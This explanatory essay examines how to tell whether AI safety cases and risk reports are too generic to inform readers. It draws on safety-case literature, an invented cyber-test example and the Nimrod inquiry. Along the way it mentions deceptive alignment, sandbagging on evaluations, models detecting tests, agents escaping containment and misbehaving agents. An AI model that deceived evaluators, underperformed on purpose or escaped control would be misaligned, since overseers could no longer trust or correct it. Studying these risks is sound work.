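# How to tell when AI safety cases and risk reports are too generic to be informative

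## What safety cases and risk reports are, and what makes one generic

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety cases and risk reports. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. A risk report sets out a developer's evidence about the risks of its systems, describes its safeguards, and estimates the risk that remains. Company boards, regulators and outside researchers read these documents to judge whether a developer should release a system, keep it running or hold it back. Such a document can run to two hundred pages and contain no false sentences, yet leave readers knowing no more about the system's safety than before. This happens when the text is generic, meaning that the developer would have written much the same words if the system had been unsafe, or about a different system.

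### Four documents and their readers

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance used to mean checking a design against fixed rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that the rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Under the safety case approach, the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to build, buy, license or release the system. The reader starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise by stating objectives, arguments, evidence and the conditions under which the conclusion holds.

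According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case is defined by arguing for an outcome, namely that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. This matters for identifying generic text because a developer can truthfully describe a process, such as "We tested the system with state-of-the-art techniques", whatever the tests found.

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on assessing and managing severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, identifies twelve companies that have published such a policy. Most of the policies name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the company promises stronger protection. The framework sets out when staff must test and what they must do in response to the results, and outsiders can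 use it to hold the company to its commitments. It covers all of the company's most capable models, so its language is deliberately general, which is reasonable.

Framework language becomes too generic when a developer reuses it in a document about one system. A safety case can build on a framework, but Buhl and colleagues insist that it must also justify the framework by explaining why a system below the thresholds is safe enough to deploy in the chosen way. A statement that the developer followed its framework doesn't provide that explanation.

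A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, covers topics from biological weapons to performance on legal work. The company uses the test results to help decide whether to launch a model. Outsiders get the card when the model is released, so for them it can inform other decisions, such as whether to use, restrict or object to the model.

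Risk reports are newer and less settled. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a document that compiles all the significant evidence useful for estimating a company's current and near-future catastrophic risk, including incidents, broken commitments and places where the evidence is too thin to rule a risk out. On this view, the report needn't state a level of risk. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), does require an overall assessment of risk, along with an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks. The company's specialists draft the report, and the chief executive and a designated officer approve it and share it with the board and the company's oversight trust. A new report is due every three to six months and covers all publicly deployed models and some internal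 ones, so it informs the decision to continue developing and deploying models more than the decision to launch any one of them.

In all four cases, the developer writes about itself. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI welcomed Anthropic's risk reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

### One model, several deployments

Safety is a property of a deployment, meaning a particular model version together with its safeguards, users, tools and permissions, although people speak loosely of whether "a model" is safe. Buhl and colleagues call much of this the "operational context", and they list who can access the model, and how, among its key elements. Each way of reaching a model is an access route. Examples include the public app, the programming interface through which other companies build products, and the separate routes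 for staff and for contractors who rate the model's answers.

The same model can have different safeguards depending on how people access it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to the general public with extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos 5.1, with some of those safeguards relaxed, to people and organisations it has vetted. Any of its enterprise customers can also buy a security product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also mentions outside organisations that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards.

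Safeguards vary for decent reasons. A filter strict enough to stop a would-be poisoner will also stop some toxicologists, and testers have to get past a model's refusals to find out what it can do. In plans from October 2024, which remain on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic proposed fitting safeguards to the setting and the expected users. Checking a partner's trustworthiness and intended use would make up for a looser filter.

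The claim that "the model has strong safeguards" is incomplete unless it specifies which version it refers to. Testing Mythos 5.1 shows roughly what the underlying model can do, while testing Fable 5.1 shows what the public will encounter. The September card identifies which of the two each evaluation used. Without that information, readers can't connect a result to the access route it is supposed to reassure them about.

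### Informativeness as a likelihood ratio

"Generic" could easily become a term of abuse for any prose one finds dull. Probability theory offers something firmer. Take a statement in a report and estimate how probable it is that the developer would make it if the deployment were acceptably safe. Then estimate how probable it is that the developer would make it if the deployment were not. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio:

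$$LR = \frac{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{unsafe})}$$

The reader's odds that the deployment is safe after reading the statement should equal their odds before reading it multiplied by the ratio. A ratio of 1 therefore leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more informative the statement is.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a deployment poses unacceptable risk, and the report opens with "Safety is central to everything we build." If 95% of developers would write that sentence whether or not the risk was acceptable, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader's estimate stays at 10%, even if the sentence is sincere.

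The report later states that the system passed a test. Safe systems pass this test with probability 0.9 and unsafe ones with probability 0.3, so the ratio is 3. The odds of safety rise from 9 to 1 to 27 to 1, and the chance of unacceptable risk falls to 1 in 28, about 3.6%. Out of a thousand such deployments, 810 of the 900 safe ones and 30 of the 100 unsafe ones pass, so 30 of the 840 that pass are unsafe.

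A failure would have been more informative. Ninety safe systems and 70 unsafe ones fail, so a reported failure raises the estimated chance that the system is unsafe from 10% to about 44%. A report can be informative by making its reader more worried, and a developer who publishes such a result has not written a generic report.

The ratio applies to the developer's statement that the system passed, which may cover more than one run of the test. Suppose the developer runs the same test three times and reports a pass if any run succeeds. If the runs are independent, a safe system earns its pass with probability 0.999 and an unsafe one with probability 0.657. The ratio drops to about 1.5, and the reader's estimate only falls to 6.8%. The statement is still "the system passed", so a reader who doesn't know how many attempts there were, or which results the developer left out, can't tell how strong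 the evidence is.

These probabilities are judgements, and two careful readers may differ by a factor of several. For some statements, though, a rough base rate exists. In METR's count, all twelve published frameworks included safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the policy. Unless one believes that all twelve companies run acceptably safe deployments, announcing these things has a ratio close to 1. Only seven of the twelve included measures to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, so that commitment distinguishes some developers from others, but the count doesn't show whether the developers that made it are safer.

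### The substitution test

A quicker check needs no numbers. Replace the system named in a passage with another one and ask whether the passage would still stand. Here is an invented sentence of a familiar type:

> We tested the assistant extensively before launch and put in place robust safeguards proportionate to the risks we identified.

Put in a rival's assistant, or an image generator, or last year's model, and nothing needs changing. Now an equally invented rewrite:

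> Twelve outside chemists each spent 40 hours trying to get working instructions for a nerve agent from version 2.1 in the public app. Two succeeded, both by spreading the request over several conversations. We have since blocked that method in the app, but it still works through the programming interface, where our filter checks one conversation at a time.

This passage would almost certainly be false if another system's name were substituted. It identifies a system version, two access routes, a test and its result, and an unresolved gap. It is also less reassuring than the first version, as specific text often is.

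The substitution test has a serious limit, because a detail can be unique to a system without being informative about its safety. "Version 2.1 finished training on 3 March, has 412 billion parameters and answers in 38 languages" describes only one system, but it could be just as true if that system were dangerous. A developer could fill pages with such details and pass the test. Some of them are still needed to identify the system. The sketch of a safety case in Buhl and colleagues lists the size of an imaginary model and the computing power used to train it, so that the reader knows which system the argument covers. It also includes a more informative detail, a margin for later improvements to the model, and requires a new safety case once they exceed it, so the reader knows when to stop relying on the document.

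The substitution test can also be too harsh. When two sibling models run behind the same filters for the same users, a true and useful sentence about one will also hold for the other. Under its policy, Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, provided it justifies the grouping. Substituting a very different product exposes only the emptiest prose. The most revealing substitute is usually the same system with the safeguard in question broken or switched off. If the developer could have published the passage unchanged in that case too, the passage gives no evidence that the safeguard works. Used this way, the test makes roughly the same comparison as the likelihood ratio, but without calculating it.

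### Vague, false, incomplete and redacted

Several other faults look like genericness from a distance, and they call for different repairs.

A statement is vague when its wording leaves unclear what would make it false. In the September card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. "Low" is vague because it doesn't specify a number. The change is still informative, because a developer with nothing to worry about would have had little reason to make it. Conversely, "We encrypt stored weights with a 256-bit key" is precise, but it is generic if every developer does it.

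A statement can be specific enough to pass the substitution test and still be false. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, at first gave the alignment risk as "low", while the body of the card gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary about two weeks later. The error was small and overstated the risk. Specific sentences are easier to get wrong than generic ones, which is one reason a cautious writer may prefer generic ones.

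An incomplete document leaves out something that would change the reader's estimate of the risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters against biological-weapons requests did not run on Anthropic's platforms for contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access through those platforms. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not considered them as a source of risk. Even if everything it said about the public products were specific, true and well supported, the report would still have missed an entire access route. Checking individual sentences won't reveal such a gap, so the reader has to start from a list of access routes and check whether the report covers each one.

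Redacted text is text that the developer wrote and then removed from the public version. According to The Next Web, Anthropic withheld one incident completely from the August 2026 report. The company had its own model review the draft, and that review counted the incident among the most informative about the model's alignment. The withheld passage still exists, and somebody with clearance can read it. Redwood Research asks developers to flag any redaction that hides information important for understanding the risk, and Anthropic's policy promises to disclose that each redaction exists. A flag tells outsiders that evidence was redacted. If a developer instead replaces the sensitive passage with a bland sentence and doesn't flag the change, outsiders see only generic text and can't tell that anything was removed.

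## The safety engineers' view: tie each argument to a stated system and use

Readers can notice that something is missing from a document only if they know what it should contain. Safety engineers therefore give the document a fixed structure. The developer sets out every step of reasoning from the test results to the conclusion that the system is safe, and ties the steps to a stated system and use. On this view, a safety case is generic if its whole argument would hold for any system, or if the developer has left out steps the argument needs.

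Developers already reason in steps, even when they don't write them down. A company that tests a model for hacking ability, gets a low score and releases the model has concluded that the low score makes the release safe. That conclusion depends on whether the test resembles real attacks, whether the testers tried hard enough, and whether the pass mark separates harmless ability from dangerous ability. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, observe that current safety techniques rely on implicit arguments of this kind, and that making them explicit can reveal specific points of disagreement. For example, two readers who disagree about whether a low score is reassuring may find that both trust the score but only one trusts the pass mark, which lets them focus their discussion on the pass mark.

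Unlike a fixed rulebook, the approach also lets developers choose the methods that suit their system. Buhl and colleagues count this flexibility as a major benefit in a field that changes so quickly. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but critics in other industries say they give false assurance.

### Components and notation

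Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They illustrate each with a sketch of an imaginary system:

- **Objectives** state what the developer has to show. In the sketch, the developer must show that the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million.
- **Arguments** are the claims that together imply the developer has met the objectives. In the sketch, the developer argues that the system lacks certain dangerous capabilities.
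- **Evidence** supports those claims. The sketch includes the names of the experts who set the capability limits, the script that runs the tests, and a report from outside testers.
- **Scope** covers the system, its access routes and the conditions under which the argument holds. Here, anyone with a free account can use the model through the programming interface, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff.

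A document that leaves out any of these is uninformative in a recognisable way. Test results with no argument leave readers to guess why the results matter, and if an argument has no stated scope, readers can't tell which version of the model it covers.

A precise objective isn't always informative, though. Goemans and colleagues state theirs in words, as "no unacceptable cyber risk", because nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for these systems. Connecting a test score to a figure like one in ten million would suggest rigour that doesn't exist. They admit that their wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation, but it is still the better choice, because readers learn nothing from an exact target if no available evidence could show whether the developer has met it.

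The type of argument determines which details readers need. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four types. An inability argument is that the system couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards, and a control argument is that it couldn't given the existing safeguards. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but reliably won't, and a deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust. A sound inability argument covers every access route, because removing a filter doesn't give a model abilities it lacks. A control argument covers only the routes where the safeguards run, so the developer has to make it again for each route.

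Engineers often draw these arguments as diagrams. The notation that many high-risk industries use is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has the following parts:

- A **goal** is a claim that the developer wants to establish.
- A **strategy** explains how the developer breaks a goal into smaller goals.
- **Evidence**, which GSN users call a "solution", is a reference to data or results that support a goal directly.
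- **Context** specifies what the goal is about, such as the version of the system and its users.
- An **assumption** is something the argument relies on without proving it.

GSN also has a box for justifications, which explain why a choice was reasonable. One type of connector links a goal to whatever supports it, and another attaches context, assumptions and justifications. The developer keeps splitting goals until each is narrow enough to settle with evidence.

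The notation includes marks for unfinished parts of an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains the marks for "uninstantiated" and "undeveloped" elements, which writers still have to complete with something more concrete. Writers who use these marks properly show readers which parts of the document are generic.

### One branch of the cyber template, empty and filled

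Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for an inability argument about hacking. They used a simpler notation than GSN, with claims, arguments and evidence in place of goals, strategies and solutions. They wrote assumptions as side-claims. The template's main claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it. They split this into a claim about conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and a claim about novel ones.

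For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method of causing harm and a target. It must test at least the easiest ones, on the reasoning that a system that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This is also an assumption, since a model could be useless to a beginner and still save a skilled team weeks of work.

One of the template's risk models concerns a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit a vulnerability in critical national infrastructure, such as a water supply. The system provides "uplift" if it lets this person perform as well as a stronger type of attacker. The next type up is a "cybersecurity apprentice", with one to three years of professional experience.

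Developers can't test this by attacking a water company, so they use proxy tasks, which are tasks they can safely run and whose results should predict performance on the real thing. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target computer. Some test whether the solver can find vulnerabilities and others whether the solver can exploit them. With its slots empty, the part about finding vulnerabilities comes to roughly this:

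> ‹System› cannot help ‹attacker› find vulnerabilities in ‹target› as well as ‹stronger attacker› can. We tested this using ‹tasks›, which resemble the real work because ‹reason›. ‹Stronger attacker› scores ‹baseline› on these tasks, so we set the threshold at ‹score›. Testers gave the system ‹tools› and spent ‹effort› getting the best performance they could from it. The system scored ‹result›, which is below the threshold.

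A developer could still fill these slots with vague phrases, such as "a suitable range of tasks".

Suppose a developer wants to release version 3.2 of Kestrel, a small assistant. All the details in the table are invented. The last column shows what happens to each entry if another model replaces Kestrel.

| Slot (GSN part) | Filled entry | With another model substituted |
|---|---|---|
| Claim (goal) | Kestrel 3.2 can't raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level at finding vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure | Fails |
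| Use (context) | Public app and programming interface; customers can't retrain the model | Fails if the access routes differ |
| Attacker (context) | A data analyst with no security training, $1,000 and three weeks | Stands |
| Tasks (strategy) | 40 exercises based on flaws in water and power software | Stands, unless the other model saw the tasks in training |
| Pass mark (assumption) | Apprentices average 18 out of 40 and analysts average 6; the system must score below 14 | Stands |
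| Tools (context) | Terminal, web browser and debugger | Needs checking, as other tools may suit the other model better |
| Effort (assumption) | 300 hours improving prompts and tools, plus retraining on 2,000 worked solutions, until the gains levelled off | Fails |
| Result (evidence) | 9 out of 40 | Fails |

The entries for the attacker and the pass mark should still hold after the substitution, because they describe people, and people don't change when the developer releases a new model. If the pass mark changed with every release, readers would have reason to suspect that the developer was adjusting it to fit the results. The entries for the claim, the effort and the result should no longer hold, because they depend on what this particular model can do.

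Filled slots also let readers check the developer's reasoning. Suppose a model really were as good as an apprentice, with a 45% chance of solving each task. If the tasks were equally hard and independent, the probability that it would score 9 or less by bad luck would be:

$$P(X \le 9) = \sum_{k=0}^{9} \binom{40}{k}\, 0.45^k\, 0.55^{40-k} \approx 0.003$$

That is about 0.3%, so bad luck is a poor explanation for Kestrel's score. The same calculation gives a 7.5% chance that an apprentice-level model would score below 14, which makes the pass mark look a little lenient. Readers couldn't work out either number if they were told only that the model "scored below the pass mark".

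The pass mark depends on how the developer measured the human baseline. Goemans and colleagues give the example of testing people who have only internet search, but they define the attackers as having access to commercial AI models. A developer has to say which comparison it used, because an analyst with a rival's chatbot may score far above 6.

How hard testers should try to draw out a model's capabilities depends on the attacker. Modest attempts may be enough when the attacker is unskilled. For sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to add tools, retrain the model on examples, and repeat until further work brings little improvement. They also want the developer to consider whether the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test.

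Kestrel's score is only one part of the argument, which also needs the developer to have chosen the right risk models, representative tasks, a meaningful pass mark and suitable test conditions, recorded the results accurately, made enough effort, and ruled out sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but they suggest that assigning probabilities would give a more measured picture. If each of these seven conditions independently has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is $0.95^7$, or about 70%. If any of them fails, the argument no longer supports the claim that Kestrel is safe, though the failure wouldn't prove that Kestrel is dangerous. Readers should therefore spend much more time on these conditions than on whether chance affected the score.

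### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or why its evidence might fail to support it. Goemans and colleagues attach several to their template. Commercial pressure might lead evaluators to pick tasks that the system does badly on. Attackers might have better, secret ways to draw out the model's capabilities, or a hostile state might have better data for retraining it. Their proposed remedies include asking outsiders to validate the choice of tasks and setting the pass mark low enough to leave a margin for error. They leave some defeaters unanswered and say that a full safety case should deal with them.

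These defeaters apply to almost any model, which is appropriate for a template, but a developer who copied them into a real safety case would show little about its own system. A defeater specific to Kestrel might be that the model ran out of its allowance of 50 steps in 11 of the 31 tasks it failed, so the low score may reflect the limit more than the model's ability. The developer reruns those 11 tasks with 500 steps, and the model solves two of them, raising its score from 9 to 11. This answer makes the system look slightly more capable but leaves it below the pass mark, and it would make no sense in a document about another model.

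Defeaters, which are doubts about steps in an argument, are central to Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and reviewing safety cases. Reviewers add each doubt to the argument as a separate element. If the developer can refute it, the refutation and its evidence also go into the case. If the doubt is correct, the developer has to revise the case. If it can't be settled, the developer must record it and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby say reviewers should be confident that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion.

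They also judge evidence by how well it discriminates between a claim and its opposite, which is what a likelihood ratio measures. A developer who is only looking for support tends to collect evidence that fits the claim without asking whether it would fit the opposite claim just as well. Writing down defeaters pushes people to ask this and leaves a record of the search for weaknesses. If a safety case lists no defeaters, readers can't tell whether the reviewers found none or didn't look for any.

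### Tests for a generic safety case

From this view, a reader can derive four tests to apply to a document.

A reader can check whether the document specifies the version, access route, attacker, tools, effort, pass mark and result. Words like "appropriate", "relevant" and "extensive" often appear where a specific value should be. "300 hours of testing" is more informative than "extensive testing", even if 300 hours was too little.

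**Are the assumptions explicit?** The reader asks what each step of the argument assumes, then checks whether the developer wrote it down. Goemans and colleagues label some of their claims as assumptions without evidence, including the claim that they have identified all the main ways in which testers can underestimate a model. The labels help critics see which claims to challenge. Another of their assumptions, that every cyberattack is either conventional or novel, is true by definition. It would therefore hold for any system, but that is no reason to mark the document down.

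A reader should be able to trace the argument from each hazard, such as an attack on a water company, to a result. The reader can also pick an impressive-looking result and ask which hazard it bears on, because long documents often contain many results that don't connect to any claim about harm.

**Has the developer answered defeaters particular to the system?** The step-limit problem with Kestrel would count, but "no test can cover every possible attack" wouldn't, because any developer could say it about any model.

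The template itself does poorly on the tracing test when it addresses novel attacks. The evidence Goemans and colleagues offer is that the developer monitors for new threats, will revise the safety case if it finds any, and can take the system offline in an emergency. These policies show how the developer would respond to harm, but they are weak evidence about whether this system could cause it, because a developer could have all three in place for a harmless model or a dangerous one. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm might occur faster than monitoring could catch it, and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

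A developer who invents the score of 9 passes all four tests as easily as one who measured it.

### What safety engineers find wrong with AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York examined the safety cases and related documents that AI alignment researchers and developers have produced. They list thirteen examples, including work by Buhl, Clymer, Goemans and their co-authors, and note that none had been formally peer reviewed. Overall, they complain that alignment researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" and its reputation from safety engineering without borrowing enough of the method.

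Timing is the biggest problem. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. Alignment researchers mostly write about the moment of deployment, and often conclude that a system is safe because tests then found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where a plane is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the argument.

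A record of the choices behind one model, such as which dangerous material the developer removed from its training data and why, is harder to reuse for another model than a generic statement that tests found no serious problems. However, such a record can end up describing only the process. Removing the material doesn't prove that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, so the developer still has to test for it. Buhl and colleagues are right to insist on outcomes. They also mention that developers in some industries start safety cases before development begins. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that discussion but consider it too brief.

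Several of their other criticisms concern the structure of the arguments. They single out the template's claim about novel cyberattacks because the template attaches evidence directly to it, with no argument explaining how the evidence supports the claim. They object to a suggestion by Clymer and colleagues that safety case arguments could become fixed standards, since safety cases exist partly to avoid rigid rules. They also criticize proposals for separate cases at different stages, such as a "pretraining safety case", because a decision at one stage can create a hazard at another.

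Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. Clymer and colleagues focus on catastrophes involving billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known hazard like goal misspecification, in which developers train a system towards the wrong objective, only becomes a hazard once the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides. They recommend starting with a systematic list of hazards, reducing the risk from each, and recording what remains. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Generic documents also tend to leave out the risk owner's name.

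Their own case study uses GSN. The top goal is that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact, and below it are two hazardous events. The first is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. The second is a model that can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and after deployment, with evidence under each goal.

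For the weapons hazard, they also give an example of risk reduction. Developers can't remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so they train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because that method is imperfect, they also train it to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner may then have to accept side effects, such as a model that flatters users more because of the human feedback.

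The case study covers much more of a system's life than the cyber template does. But its evidence comes from published research, not from tests of a particular system, so almost any developer could put its own model's name at the top. It works well as a pattern for others to fill in, though it would fail the substitution test if a developer submitted it as a finished safety case. Even with a thorough method, safety engineers need access to a particular system to make an argument specific.

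### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Some developers now want to apply the approach before a model is finished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

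The guidelines came after several incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Broadly, a developer would have to show that training doesn't reward bad behaviour, that the model can't escape its test environment, and that staff would notice a dangerous action and stop the run in time. The suggestions include checking the training data for tasks that models can cheat on, tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested, and storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

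Some of these practices would look identical in every safety case. Tamper-proof records are worth having, but a developer can keep them whether or not the model has tried to escape. Other suggestions would produce evidence about the specific training run. OpenAI wants developers to attack their own containment systems using saved copies of the model from that run. The developer could then report in its safety case which copy the testers used, how long they tried, which gaps they found and whether they closed them. OpenAI also recommends thresholds for test awareness that would block a run, which are informative only if the developer states the threshold and the model's result.

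In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi thought the guidelines would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them, but wasn't sure they would be enough. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a safety case that satisfied them wouldn't show that the finished model was safe to release. OpenAI's later post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, also covers internal and external deployment.

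### Do templates encourage copying?

One objection is that templates make generic text easier to produce. If every developer fills in the same form, a busy employee can resubmit last year's safety case with only the model's name changed.

Defenders of templates can reply that the form also makes copying easier to catch. A skipped step leaves an empty slot in a template, while in free prose it may leave no visible gap. Reviewers can also compare two safety cases slot by slot. If Kestrel 4 has the same 300 hours of effort and the same score of 9 out of 40 as Kestrel 3.2, they should ask whether anyone tested Kestrel 4. An unchanged pass mark needs less explanation, because it describes people rather than the model. Reviewers still have to decide when changes to a deployment call for a new safety case, but a template at least shows them which entries to recheck.

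This reply works well for copied entries, but less well when the developer has copied the choice of slots. Suppose Kestrel 4 can work for days without supervision, and the developer fills in the old template with new tests and results. Every entry will be specific and up to date, but the attacker slot will still describe a human with a $1,000 budget, and nothing in the document will cover what the model might do by itself. A reviewer who only checks whether the slots are full would approve it. Goemans and colleagues list autonomous systems among the subjects that need further research, and say that perhaps the core challenge for these safety cases is not knowing whether one has found all the relevant risk models.

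## The critics' view: safety cases tend to become paperwork

A safety case can have specific details in every section and still miss a hazard that kills people. Critics who have studied safety cases in older industries think this tends to happen. A company that needs an approved safety case before it can operate has a strong reason to finish the document, and a much weaker reason to look for hazards while writing it. If the critics are right, these incentives produce generic text, and a better template can only partly fix the problem. Their best-known example is a British military aircraft.

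### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review, which the government published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the executive summary, in which he concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. The flaws dated from about 1969, when the manufacturers fitted the duct, about 1979, when they added more hot-air equipment, and about 1989, when they installed permanent refuelling gear.

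Regulations introduced in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. According to the passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third. The company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

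The engineers listed the fire risk from the duct as Hazard H73, but BAE Systems never assessed it properly. When the company handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. For many of these hazards, it had only vaguely recommended further work. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately kept the scale of the unfinished work from its customer. The ministry's team didn't read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

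In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the Nimrod safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. He added that it didn't address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where fuel could meet pipes at 400 degrees. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's base had helped to write it, and very few knew it existed. According to an appendix to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), it could be accessed in full only from one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

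Hardly anyone working on the Nimrod's safety case seems to have expected to find a serious problem. The aircraft had flown successfully for 30 years, so people assumed it was "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as a box-ticking exercise. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the result as paperwork where there should have been analysis.

The Nimrod's good record over thirty years of flying is evidence, but it came largely from a period when the aircraft was equipped and used differently. For about 20 of those years it had no permanent refuelling gear. It was also younger then, and the air force flew it less intensively than it later did over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. A hot-air duct on another Nimrod ruptured in November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, so newer evidence was also available.

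The Nimrod safety case was partly generic, but its "Open" entries were highly informative because anyone who counted them would have learned that the work was far from done. Readers who looked at the presentation and skipped the reports were partly responsible for the failure.

### Kelly's seven traps

Tim Kelly of the University of York, who helped develop the modern method, had already described much of this in his article "Are Safety Cases Working?", published in the Safety Critical Systems Club newsletter in January 2008. Haddon-Cave thought many of the people selling safety cases should have to read it. Kelly lists seven traps, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation reproduces for its inspectors. The last column below gives a sign of each trap that a reader could notice in the finished document.

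| Trap | What goes wrong | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Apologetic safety case | The writers explain a flaw away because a redesign would cost too much | An admitted fault, then an excuse, and no change to the design |
| Document-centric view | The team sets out to produce a document, not a compelling argument | Progress measured in pages, versions and signatures |
| Approximation to the truth | A smooth summary hides the rough edges | "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", with only a pointer to a list of hazards |
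| Prescriptive safety case | The work becomes routine, a parade of detail | The same headings as last time, and details that support no particular claim |
| Shelf-ware | Nobody opens the document again | No revisions since approval, although the system has changed |
| Imbalance of skills | The company has people who can write the case but nobody who can challenge it | No record of an objection that altered the text |
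| Illusion of pictures | Large, colourful diagrams make everyone overconfident | A diagram too big to check, whose boxes mostly repeat the headings |

Kelly considered the document-centric view the biggest of the traps. It is also the hardest to detect from outside, since a team that only wanted a document may still produce a polished one. Another trap, the "approximation to the truth", is much easier to catch if the list of hazards is available, because the reader can count the unresolved entries and compare the count with the summary.

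The nuclear regulator reports other problems from its own inspections. Writers make an unsupported assumption, then treat it as fact a few chapters later. They defer awkward problems to an action plan with no firm dates. They also fall back on expert judgement, which usually favours the claim, although sound judgement must sometimes conclude that a claim fails unless further improvements are made.

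A reader can roughly check this last habit by counting. Suppose a document relies on 30 expert judgements, and honest experts would judge against the developer one time in ten. If the judgements are independent, the chance that all 30 are favourable is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as having fixed every problem the experts raised before writing the document, but then the document should describe the fixes.

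These problems extend beyond one aircraft. Haddon-Cave complained that consultants padded military safety cases to justify their invoices, and that in some firms secretaries had prepared them. He also cited Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, in which a former railway inspector testified that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

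### Confirmation bias

Kelly's traps are mistakes that a careful team might avoid, but Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the trouble starts with the goal. She argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) that people who set out to show that a system is safe look mainly for evidence that it is, and interpret ambiguous results favorably. This is confirmation bias, and it doesn't require dishonesty. Designers already believe in their design, and safety analysts who share their goal will mostly repeat what the designers have already thought of. Leveson would have the analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes a related objection to safety cases for AI.

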